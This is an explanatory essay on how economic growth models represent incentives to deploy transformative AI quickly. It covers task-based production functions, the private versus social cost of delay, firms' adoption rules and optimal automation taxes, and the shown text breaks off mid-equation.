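# How economic growth models represent the incentives for rapid deployment of transformative AI

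## What growth models are and three meanings of deployment speed

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over years or decades. Economists use these models to work out why incomes rise, how extra saving or research affects later incomes, and, more recently, how transformative AI would change the economy. Transformative AI usually means AI that can do most or all human work, so that growth, wages or labour's share of income break with their historical pattern.

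People often cite these models to explain why AI companies and governments move fast, or to argue that they should, on the grounds that the gains are so large that every month counts. But a large gain to the economy does not by itself give anyone a reason to hurry, because whoever decides the speed of deployment usually receives only part of the gains and bears only part of the losses. Many growth models don't include this decision.

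### Output and its growth

A growth model is built around a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest version has two inputs, capital $K$ (machines, buildings, computers) and labour $L$, so output is $Y = F(K, L)$. Economists normally assume that doubling both inputs doubles output. Technology multiplies each input, by $A$ for capital and $B$ for labour, so that $Y = F(AK, BL)$. Better technology therefore has the same effect on output as more machines or more workers.

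How far extra machines can take the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. For left shoes and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels, it is zero, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) put it in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a review of the field. For two inputs that do exactly the same job it is infinite. A common production function with a constant elasticity $\epsilon$ is

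$$Y = [(AK)^{\rho} + (BL)^{\rho}]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\epsilon - 1}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose every quantity starts at 1 and capital then grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and more capital can never raise it above 1 because the supply of labour is fixed. With an elasticity of 2, output rises from 4 to 121. The same arithmetic applies to substitution between tasks, so when the elasticity is low, the tasks AI cannot do limit total output. In the later edition of their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this elasticity to define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They put today's elasticity at no more than one.

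An invention can raise output once, or it can raise the rate at which output grows from then on. If an economy grows at 2% a year, a one-off gain of 10% leaves it 10% richer than it would otherwise have been, both next year and in fifty years, because growth returns to 2%. A lasting rise in the growth rate from 2% to 3% takes about ten years to match that gain, but after fifty years the economy is 63% richer than it would otherwise have been. Europe before 1700 had many inventions and very little growth. The heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press had no noticeable effect on the long-run growth of Sweden or Britain, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a popular account of that year's economics prize. From the early nineteenth century, many industrialised countries grew at almost 2% a year, which doubles income over a working life.

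### What a model takes as given

Every model has endogenous variables, which it explains, and exogenous variables, which the modeller supplies from outside. The Brown University course notes *Models in Economics* describe exogenous variables as the inputs we provide. In a model of harvests, the weather is exogenous. Ouliaris, in *Economic Models*, an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, gives tax rates and government spending as other examples.

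Where the modeller draws this line determines how the model can be used. Ouliaris explains that if the equations are derived from people pursuing their own aims, a user can change a policy and trace how people's reactions lead to the result. If the equations only summarise past data, the model may forecast better in the near term, but a user cannot use it to work out how people would change their behaviour under a new policy.

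Growth theory has a confusing habit here. Economists call a growth model endogenous when it explains where technology comes from, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the pace of technology is somebody's decision. Often it isn't. A standard formula, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

$$\dot{B} = \theta B^{\phi}(SL)^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the rate at which workers' productivity $B$ improves. The right side contains the stock of technology so far, which can help or hinder further discovery depending on $\phi$, and the number of researchers, which is the share $S$ of the workforce $L$. The remaining terms set how productive research is and how much researchers duplicate each other's work. The equation therefore explains technological progress as a result of research, but it doesn't determine $S$. Trammell and Korinek suggest simply letting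 a government choose $S$ and pay the researchers out of taxes. That is a sensible shortcut for studying growth, but it leaves out any reason why a company would want research to go faster.

### The planner and the market

A modeller who does include decisions can solve the model in two ways. The first is to find a market equilibrium, in which each household and firm does the best it can for itself at the going prices, and prices settle where supply equals demand. The second is to imagine a social planner who controls everything and chooses for everyone's welfare. Economists use the planner to find the best possible outcome, and sometimes just to avoid modelling markets. Using a planner is convenient but requires a large assumption. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony, before working through one such model of AI risk, assumes that society can decide collectively about AI and adds "a big if!"

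Under textbook conditions the two solutions agree. They differ when there is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor ignores. For example, suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a system six months early. Its customers would gain another $3 billion, but the early release would also cause $10 billion in expected damage across the whole population, of which the developer would pay $100 million. The developer releases early because it expects to gain $900 million. A planner would wait because the gains and losses to everyone add up to a loss of $6 billion.

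Economists describe the same gap as the difference between the private return, which is what the party that acts gains, and the social return, which is what everyone together gains. This gap can make an unregulated market innovate too slowly or too fast, and the direction can differ from market to market. Innovative firms keep on average only about 2% of the value they create, according to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Trammell and Korinek cite, so they may well do too little research. The growth model of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 prize, includes this effect, because later inventors build on an old product's ideas after its profits have ended. It also includes an opposite effect, which the Nobel Prize account calls business stealing, where part of the winner's gain comes from its rivals' losses. Suppose the leading product earns its maker $100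 million a year and a rival launches one worth $5 million a year more to customers. If the customers switch at the old price, the rival gains $100 million, the old leader loses $100 million, and society gains $5 million.

### Danger, wealth and time

Models that weigh growth against catastrophe also use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) uses it for the risk of existential catastrophe in each period. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years and a 37% chance of avoiding it for a hundred.

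The curvature of utility describes how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from the next pound, and at 2 a quarter as much. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people become. At 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the first doubling from today's income delivers half of everything that unlimited wealth could add. Charles Jones means this limit when he describes utility at a curvature of 2 or more as bounded in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

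The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year that it lies in the future. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance for judging public projects, sets it at 3.5% for the first thirty years, so that £100 in ten years' time counts as £71 today. The Treasury builds the figure from the other two:

$$3.5\% = 0.5\% \text{ (impatience)} + 1\% \text{ (catastrophe)} + 1.0 \times 2\% \text{ (curvature times growth)}.$$

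The last term is there because people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra pound will do less for them.

These values are not settled. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommend a curvature of 1.25 and an overall rate of 3%. They also lower the risk-free part of the rate by half a percentage point to account for rare disasters, whereas the Treasury's catastrophe term raises the rate by a full point. The two adjustments seem to cover different kinds of disaster. Savings are worth more after a disaster that leaves people poor, which justifies a lower rate, but they are worth nothing if nobody survives, which justifies a higher one. Transformative AI would surely be large enough to change the economy around it, and for projects of that size Freeman and Groom recommend calculating welfare explicitly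 rather than relying on a central rate.

According to a UK government policy paper, a high value for the catastrophe term means that society should consume relatively more in the near term, before the shock arrives. This is reasonable if the danger is an asteroid. But the hazard rate from AI may depend on how and how soon AI is developed, and a modeller who enters it as a constant assumes that speed makes no difference to safety.

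### Three speeds

"Deployment speed" can mean the pace of capability research, the date of release, or the rate at which firms adopt what developers have released. Laboratories and their funders set the pace of research, a developer's management (sometimes with a regulator) picks the release date, and thousands of customers make the decisions that determine the rate of adoption. A design can go unused for a very long time, as Leonardo's helicopters did. In a model that Trammell and Korinek adapt from the economist Robin Hanson, robots that could replace human workers are feasible from the start, but firms build none until a robot costs less than a worker's wage.

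The three speeds can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 12 and releases it at once, and half of its business customers are using it two years later, in month 36. Now suppose a regulator requires six months of outside testing before release. Engineers who would have worked on a rushed launch stay in research, so the developer finishes the model in month 10 and releases it in month 16. Insurers will cover firms that use a tested model, so half the customers are using it a year later, in month 28. Research and adoption are faster than without the rule, but release is later. Whether the rule slowed AI down depends on which speed one means, and a growth model of one speed is weak evidence about the others.

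### Who chooses, and what they gain and lose

To tell whether a model explains a deployment speed or assumes it, we can ask who chooses the speed, what the chooser gains from each month saved, and how much of the cost the chooser bears. In the earlier example of a rushed release, the developer chooses the speed, gains about $167 million from each month saved, and bears 1% of the expected damage. Changing any of these, for instance by making the developer liable for a fifth of the damage, also changes the release date.

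A model that answers all three questions has an explicit link, meaning that it derives the effect of economic gain on speed from somebody's choice. Otherwise the link is assumed, and the modeller sets the speed from outside as a date, a path or a fitted number. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, feeds future paths of AI capability into a model and calculates the resulting paths of GDP, wages and unemployment. Nobody in the model decides how fast capability should advance. This is not a problem for studying what a given path would do to jobs, but it means the paper cannot serve as evidence that economic gain makes developers hurry.

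A single model can have both kinds of link. In the robot example, the link to adoption is explicit: firms choose when to adopt, gain the difference between the wage and the cost of the robot, and do not bear the displaced worker's losses. But the falling cost of robots, which is where research would come in, is set outside the model. Planner models also have full answers to all three questions, since the planner chooses, gains whatever anyone gains and bears whatever anyone bears. That link is explicit too, but the planner is hypothetical. The link is relevant to how fast society ought to go, whereas a company setting a release date weighs different gains and losses.

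The first step in linking the gains from AI to deployment speed is to consider how large the gains are and how much would be lost by delay, which Trammell and Korinek's review covers. The next is adoption by firms and the investment that expected gains attract, which is the subject of GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI. The third is how much catastrophe risk people would accept for the sake of growth, weighed against the option value of waiting, which is the gain from delaying a hard-to-reverse step until more is known. The last is competition, which race models cover by examining the profit or power that the first developer or state to arrive would win, and whether rivals tempted to race could agree on pacing, meaning deliberately slower development.

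## How much output AI adds and what delay costs

### The tasks AI cannot do

If software reads a hospital's scans for free, the hospital still needs staff to position each patient, and it can scan only as many people as they can position. Most growth models of AI apply this logic to the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe output as a combination of a very large number of tasks. With $X_i$ as the quantity of task $i$ and $A$ as the general level of technology,

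$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0.$$

A negative $\rho$ means that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. Machines do the automated tasks and workers do the rest. If machines do a share $\beta$ of all tasks, and each input spreads evenly over its own tasks, the equation becomes

$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

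When $\beta$, the share of tasks that are automated, rises, capital spreads across more tasks and workers concentrate on fewer. Output rises as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive, even though machines take over the work.

The low elasticity also limits how much output AI can add. Suppose an economy has 100 workers spread over 100 tasks, and an AI does 20 of the tasks for free. If the economy needs all the tasks in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero), the workers move to the other 80 tasks and do 25% more of each, so output rises by 25%. A better AI for the same 20 tasks adds nothing more. At an elasticity of 0.5, the free tasks partly substitute for the others, and output rises by 56%. At an elasticity of one, the possible increase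 in output has no limit.

The gain therefore depends heavily on a number that economists know only roughly. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a lower value in their 2026 work on tasks of this kind, or "weak links". At 0.25, the gain in the example would be 35%.

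The limit on output rises steeply as fewer tasks are left to automate. At an elasticity of 0.5, free AI in 90% of tasks would multiply output by 100, and free AI in 99% of tasks by 10,000. A year's delay in automating the first tasks therefore loses much less output than a year's delay in automating the last ones.

Aghion and colleagues use the model to show that growth and capital's share of income can look ordinary even when nearly all tasks are automated. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share levels off at about a third because automated goods become so cheap that people spend little of their income on them. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2% a year.

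Nobody in the model chooses that 1%. Aghion and colleagues consider making automation depend on research effort, but they conclude that economists don't yet know enough to specify how, so they treat its path as given. They also fix the share of output that the economy invests. People in the model therefore can't speed up automation, even if they would profit from it.

### Automating production and automating research

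In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek treat automating production and automating research separately, and they get very different results.

Once machines can do all production work, they can build more machines without waiting for more workers. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then speeds up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Scarce land and minerals slow this down but don't stop it. If capital receives a share $\alpha$ of income, a fixed factor such as land or labour receives the rest, and technology improves at a rate $g_A$, output grows in the long run at

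$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}.$$

Capital's share of income is about 33% today, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives growth of 1.5% a year. If production were fully automated and natural resources received 5% of income, capital's share would be 95%, and the same rate of improvement would give growth of 20% a year.

Automating research alone sets off a weaker chain of effects. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. But new ideas also become harder to find. In terms of the research equation given earlier, the strength of this loop depends on

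$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi},$$

which is how much technology growth each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole. A 1% improvement in technology would then lead to a further third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on, until the total reached 1.5%. Long-run growth would be one and a half times as fast as before, compared with about thirteen times as fast when machines take over production.

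If $r$ is above one, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. Aghion and colleagues show that fully automated research makes income infinite in finite time if $\phi$ is above zero. But the best-known economy-wide estimate implies a $\phi$ of about −2 if researchers don't duplicate each other's work, which is evidence against such a singularity.

Evidence from computing is more favourable. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which gives an $r$ of 5. Trammell and Korinek also report an estimate above one for AI software. These figures may be too high, because some of the progress attributed to each industry's own researchers may have come from elsewhere. AI researchers may also need data from the real economy, which a data centre cannot produce on its own.

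Even a weak feedback loop could produce a short burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Such a burst might bring machines that automate production sooner, and their earlier arrival could account for most of the economic value of automated research.

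### How fast tasks fall to machines

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks human tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation they require. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all human work. As computing improves, machines take over more complex tasks. Human tasks may have a maximum complexity, because the brain has finite computing power. If so, machines eventually take over all of them. If there is no maximum, people always have some work left.

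In Korinek and Suh's model, automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from workers, while new capital raises them by making the remaining work more productive. They find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but can fall well before machines can do every task if automation outpaces the build-up of capital. A delay that lowers total output could therefore leave workers better off for a time.

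The speed of automation is set outside the model. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a baseline scenario with full automation within 20 years and an aggressive one with full automation within 5. Korinek takes both dates from the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI. An earlier article, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), assigns a probability above 10% to each of these scenarios and to a third in which displaced workers find more productive jobs. The scenarios are a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, but the faster timeline in the 5-year case does not result from companies choosing to automate sooner for profit.

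### High and low estimates

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) was an early low estimate. Acemoglu adds up the cost savings from AI across tasks and weights each saving by the task's share of spending. Korinek and colleagues use the same method for their productivity estimates:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a.$$

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of tasks that AI affects, $d$ is how often people or firms use AI for those tasks, and $a$ is the gain each time (in logarithms, so 0.45 means about 57% more output for the same cost). Their modest scenario has 20% of tasks affected, AI used 20% of the time, and a gain of 0.30, which comes to 0.7%. The extreme scenario has 50%, 60% and 0.80, which comes to about 14%. Each input is at most three times as large as in the modest scenario, but the product is twenty times as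 large.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | AI lowers the cost of some production tasks; no automated research | Slightly smaller than in the modest scenario |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI takes part in 4% of the economy's work by 2030 and raises productivity there by 35% | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030; growth of 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% of work; productivity up 57% | GDP 8.3% higher; growth of 5.4% |
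| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% of work; productivity more than doubles | GDP 32.4% higher; growth of 15.4% |
| Trammell and Korinek, research automated | Machines do all research but not production; economy-wide estimate of $r$ | Long-run growth 1.5 times as fast |
| Trammell and Korinek, production automated | Machines do all production; natural resources earn 5% of income | Long-run growth about 13 times as fast |

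Work since 2024 suggests that Acemoglu's method can give almost any answer, depending on its inputs. The method also measures productivity, and GDP can rise much more than productivity because businesses add capital. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. The GDP gain depends heavily on how readily investors supply that capital, ranging in the extreme scenario from 21% when capital is scarce to 43% when it is freely available at an unchanged return.

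The low estimate may still be right. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the share of affected tasks at 14%, which they consider conservative, and the use of AI within those tasks at 10%. Together these figures imply a productivity gain of about 0.3% so far. Their three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so the small effect visible in economic data so far is consistent with both a small eventual effect and the start of a very large one.

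Anthropic, which develops and sells the Claude models, runs the institute that published these scenarios, so the publisher has an interest in how large people think the gains from AI will be. The 14% also comes from records of how people use Claude. But Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and publish a tool that lets anyone change the assumptions. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, and they find that AI's help with research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They say this figure is probably a lower bound, because the model omits some ways research could speed up automation.

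### The cost of a year's delay

A one-off 10% gain in output that arrives a year late costs 10% of one year's output. For the United States, which produced about $29 trillion in 2024 according to the figure Trammell and Korinek cite, this would be $2.9 trillion. After that year, output is the same as it would have been without the delay. The total cost is much the same if the gain arrives gradually. If it builds up by one percentage point a year for ten years, a year's delay costs about 1% of output in each of those years.

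A lasting rise in growth is far more expensive to delay. If growth could rise from 2% to 5% now but does so a year late, the economy grows by 2% in the missed year and then by 5% a year from a lower starting point. Compared with the path without the delay, output in every later year is

$$\frac{1.02}{1.05} \approx 0.971,$$

or about 3% lower. The percentage never shrinks, and the loss in dollars gets bigger as the economy grows.

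By the same calculation, delaying AI's effects by a year in the 2026 scenarios would lower output at the start of 2030 by 0.4% in the modest scenario, 3.3% in the substantial one and 12.5% in the extreme one. Someone who says that every month counts is implicitly assuming one of the scenarios in the table. The scenarios end in 2030, so we can't tell from them whether the fast growth would last or be a one-off gain spread over several years.

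The harm from a permanent 3% loss also depends on how we value income in a much richer future. The Treasury's rates for impatience and catastrophe add up to 1.5% a year. At this discount rate, and with a curvature of utility of 1, delaying lasting growth harms wellbeing about twenty times as much as delaying the one-off gain. Raising the curvature to 2 reduces this to about five times, because losses then count for less when they fall on richer people, and most of this loss falls on people far richer than we are.

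All these figures assume that nobody makes up the lost year. This is plausible if the delay is in research, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. It is less plausible if a developer postpones a release while its researchers keep working. Customers could then skip a version and adopt a better one, and the economy might return to its original path within a year or two. In that case the delay would cost about 3% of output only during that period.

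### Who gains from a year saved

Most of the models above don't show that developers have a powerful incentive to hurry, because the modeller sets the pace of automation. Korinek and colleagues, for instance, draw curves from their readings for mid-2026 to values they chose for 2030. The main exception in Trammell and Korinek's review is the robot model described earlier. Readers infer the incentive from the size of the gain, for example from the claim that a year's delay lowers output by 3% for ever.

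To test the inference, we need to know how much of the gain goes to whoever sets the speed. Three percent of US output is about $870 billion a year. If AI developers together kept 2% of that, the average share for innovating firms in the Nordhaus estimate mentioned earlier, they would gain about $17 billion by arriving a year sooner. That is a large incentive for a company, but it is a fiftieth of what society gains, so if it were their only incentive, developers would have too little reason to hurry.

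If a rival with an equally good system is one month behind, society waits only one extra month when the leading developer takes a year off, and the loss is about $70 billion a year instead of $870 billion. The leader, however, may lose nearly all its customers. Its private loss could still be close to $17 billion, which is about a quarter of society's loss, compared with a fiftieth when there was no rival. Most of what the leader loses would go to the rival. The economic gain is the same in both cases, but the leader's incentive to hurry, relative to the social benefit, is about twelve times stronger with the rival.

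The scenarios paper cannot show which case is closer to the truth. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets in which the price of each piece of work equals its cost, so no AI developer in the model earns a profit from being early. The extra income in the extreme scenario goes to owners of capital in general. Their income is 81% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Total pay in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work falls by 31%, including pay lost through job losses.

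Those workers would probably welcome a delay, and a government that depends on their votes might want one too, even with GDP up by a third. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI and still leave everyone else better off. They add that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent. Voters' support for faster deployment therefore depends partly on whether they expect to receive any of the gains.

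Growth models in which private profit determines the pace of research give the clearest reason to doubt the inference. In these models, which follow Aghion and Howitt, an inventor earns profits only until someone else invents something better. Suppose a new production process costs $300 million to develop and earns $100 million a year. If a better process appears every ten years, the inventor earns $1 billion, for a profit of $700 million. If AI speeds up research so that a better process appears every year, the inventor earns $100 million and loses $200 million. Investors who expect this won't pay for the research, and progress slows until inventions last long enough to recover their costs.

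Trammell and Korinek explain that in these models, very fast growth can be technically possible but not happen because nobody would profit from funding it. Aghion and colleagues show that AI could slow or even end growth if some steps in research still need people. AI speeds up the automated steps, which makes inventions obsolete sooner, so investors lose their reason to pay for the human part. This mechanism explicitly links economic gain to speed, but the link can run in the opposite direction from the one people usually infer.

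## When firms adopt AI

AI adds little to output until firms other than its developers use it, however fast the developers move. Those firms have their own reasons to hurry or wait. An insurer, for example, compares the cost of an AI service with the cost of its staff. It doesn't earn the developer's profit or worry about the developer's rivals.

### The cost rule

Most growth models with an adoption decision use some version of a rule from Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. New machines in this model save labour but need more capital, so firms buy them only where workers are productive and therefore expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, apply the rule to one task at a time. If a worker earns $W$ an hour and completes $\gamma$ units of the task in that hour, and a machine costs $R$ per unit, the firm uses the machine when

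$$R \le \frac{W}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 20 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs $1.50. An AI service costs $6 an invoice today, including the time someone spends checking its work, and the price halves every year. It falls to $3 after one year and $1.50 after two, and at that point the firm switches. In general, if the price starts at $P_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $g$, the firm adopts at

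$$t^* = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{P_0\,\gamma}{W}.$$

Like the robot model described earlier, this model makes the link to adoption explicit but takes the falling price as given. A firm in a country where clerks earn $15 an hour switches a year later, because each invoice costs it only 75 cents in wages. Zeira finds that such differences in adoption considerably widen the productivity gap between countries.

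The rule gives a date for switching, but a firm that switches slightly late loses very little. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 invoices a year. One month after the two costs cross, the AI saves it about 8 cents an invoice, or $700 a month. A year after they cross, the saving is $6,250 a month. The small loss from a short delay may partly explain why firms with similar costs adopt at quite different times.

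Acemoglu and Restrepo's version also distinguishes the tasks machines can do from the tasks firms can profitably automate. If technology limits automation, firms use each new capability as soon as it appears. If cost limits it, a new capability adds nothing to output until it becomes cheaper to use or wages rise. In that case, faster research could have no effect on adoption for a while, even though every firm in the model responds instantly to prices.

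Adoption also affects wages, which can rise or fall, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Higher wages make further automation worthwhile, which sustains automation in Zeira's model, as Nakamura and Zeira (2018) explain in *Automation and Unemployment*. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages are most likely to fall when machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, because firms then save little but still displace workers. Lower wages discourage further automation, so AI that is only slightly cheaper than human labor could slow its own spread.

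### Costs of switching

The invoice firm would probably also have to pay for installation. Suppose this costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10%, and the firm expects to use the AI indefinitely. It should wait until the annual saving covers the interest on the installation cost, which happens just over a month after the two running costs become equal. If the installation cost is falling by 30% a year, the best delay grows to about five months, because waiting also makes installation cheaper. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) discusses how changes in the fixed cost of adoption affect who adopts a technology and when.

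Economists also commonly assume that integration gets harder as it proceeds, because firms begin with the easiest tasks. They usually represent this with a quadratic adjustment cost, which rises with the square of the share of tasks automated. Automating the second half of a firm's tasks then costs three times as much as automating the first half. A firm may therefore stop well short of full automation, even when running the AI costs less than paying workers in every task.

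The largest costs of adopting AI may come from the new processes, products, business models and human capital it requires, rather than from software. National accounts measure most of these investments poorly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years of a major technology and overstate it later. Suppose a company with 100 staff and $10 million of output assigns 10 people to redesign its work around AI for a year. Its measured output falls to $9 million because the redesign isn't counted, even though it is worth at least $1 million if the managers are right. When output later rises to $11.5 million, statisticians record a jump in productivity, although part of it is the return on the uncounted investment.

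The effect was large for earlier computing. After counting these investments in hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they described the AI-related effect as small but growing, though that assessment is now old. The J-curve is mainly a result about measurement. It shows that weak productivity figures are compatible with rapid adoption, but also with AI that doesn't work very well.

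Many models replace all of these costs with a diffusion curve. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, uses the logistic curve

$$\dot a = \kappa\,a(1-a),$$

where $a$ is the share of eventual automation that has already happened and $\kappa$ is the speed. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point, and slows again as few tasks remain. With $\kappa = 0.44$, going from 10% to 90% takes ten years, and doubling $\kappa$ cuts this to five. The curve fits the history of many technologies reasonably well, but a modeller who simply picks a value for $\kappa$ is assuming the link.

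### Adoption in 2026

In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share of US firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question. The figures were reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and by the economist Alex Tabarrok. If adoption followed a logistic curve through those two points and eventually reached every firm, it would take about nine more years to reach 90%. This projection is rough because it rests on only two points. The survey also counts firms rather than tasks, so a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated a department. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with models in which all firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the work, unless AI is still too expensive for most of them.

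Large firms are further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on profit before interest and tax (EBIT) stayed at 37%. Either a J-curve, in which firms pay for the reorganisation before they earn anything from it, or a wave of disappointing projects would produce this pattern, and the survey can't distinguish the two. In either case, a model that adds the full saving to profits on the day of adoption would get the timing wrong.

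Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, a 180% increase in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding were a little over a third of the work and nothing else had sped up. A model that assumes instant adoption could therefore have the right number of users and still greatly overstate the gain in output, because the rest of the production process has not caught up.

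### When private adoption is too fast

Adoption that is slow by these measures could still be too fast for society. Acemoglu and Restrepo give a reason. Suppose the labour market keeps a worker's wage at $30 an hour, although the best alternative use of the worker's time is worth only $20. If an AI can do the same work for $25, the firm saves $5 an hour by automating. But society spends $25 on the AI to free up time worth $20, so it loses $5.

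Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers who lose income early and recover some of it later. These workers would like to borrow but often can't. Suppose a displaced clerk earns $20,000 a year while retraining and $35,000 afterwards. If the curvature of utility is 1, an extra dollar during retraining is worth 1.75 times as much to the clerk as a dollar after it. But firms discount their profits at the market interest rate, which reflects people who aren't short of cash. They ignore that automation takes income from displaced workers when those workers need it most. This externality would exist even with only one firm.

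Beraja and Zorzi fit a larger version of the model to the wages of US occupations since 1980. Without intervention, half of the transition takes 16 years. If the government can tax automation but cannot fully compensate displaced workers, the best policy extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at roughly 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. These effects are modest, and they come from the automation of routine jobs over several decades. If AI displaced workers faster, or across most occupations at once, their losses could be much larger, but they would also have fewer unautomated jobs to move into, so slowing automation would help them less.

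Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar tax, but for distributional reasons instead. In their model, workers have no insurance against the disruption and are slow to leave the affected jobs (only 2.7% of those in routine jobs leave each year). For the automation of routine jobs in the US, they calculate an optimal tax of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, which the government would then phase out.

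But Lehr and Restrepo estimate no gain from slower technological progress, even without the tax. Slower progress and a tax both delay automation and support wages, but only the tax raises revenue. If an AI service costs $1.00 and a 10% tax raises the price to $1.10, the government collects ten cents and can return it to households. If the service costs $1.10 because research was slower, society uses up ten cents' worth of extra resources to provide it. Their result therefore supports slowing adoption but not research, at least for the harm they consider, which doesn't include the risk of catastrophe.

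Levy Yeyati fixes how much automation eventually happens and varies only its speed, $\kappa$. Displaced workers enter a retraining system with limited capacity, and if the queue gets too long, some leave the labour force permanently. If 40% of workers will eventually lose their current tasks, the peak flow is 4.4% of the workforce a year at $\kappa = 0.44$ and 8.8% at twice that speed. Each firm that automates lengthens the queue for workers displaced by other firms, but ignores the delay and the permanent exits this causes. More retraining capacity raises the best speed, so retraining policy and policy on the speed of automation are complements. In the sequel, Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), the best speed is also higher when the displaced workers are younger.

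I find the queue more convincing than the claim that the market always adopts AI faster than is best. Levy Yeyati derives that claim by removing the social costs that firms ignore from the planner's condition. This assumes that firms capture the whole gain in output from faster adoption. If customers receive part of that gain through lower prices, firms also have too little incentive to adopt, and the market could move faster or slower than is best. The basic version also leaves out the wage increases that come from higher output, and Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this overstates the case for intervention.

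*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competition between firms that adopt AI when the workers they displace are also customers. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earns $50,000 with an AI that costs $15,000, saving $35,000. If the worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest in the same sector, the sector loses $17,500 in sales. If ten identical firms share the market, the one that automates bears only $1,750 of this loss.

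With $s$ as the saving per task, $\ell$ as the lost sales, $N$ as the number of firms and $k$ as the difficulty of integration, each firm automates a share

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

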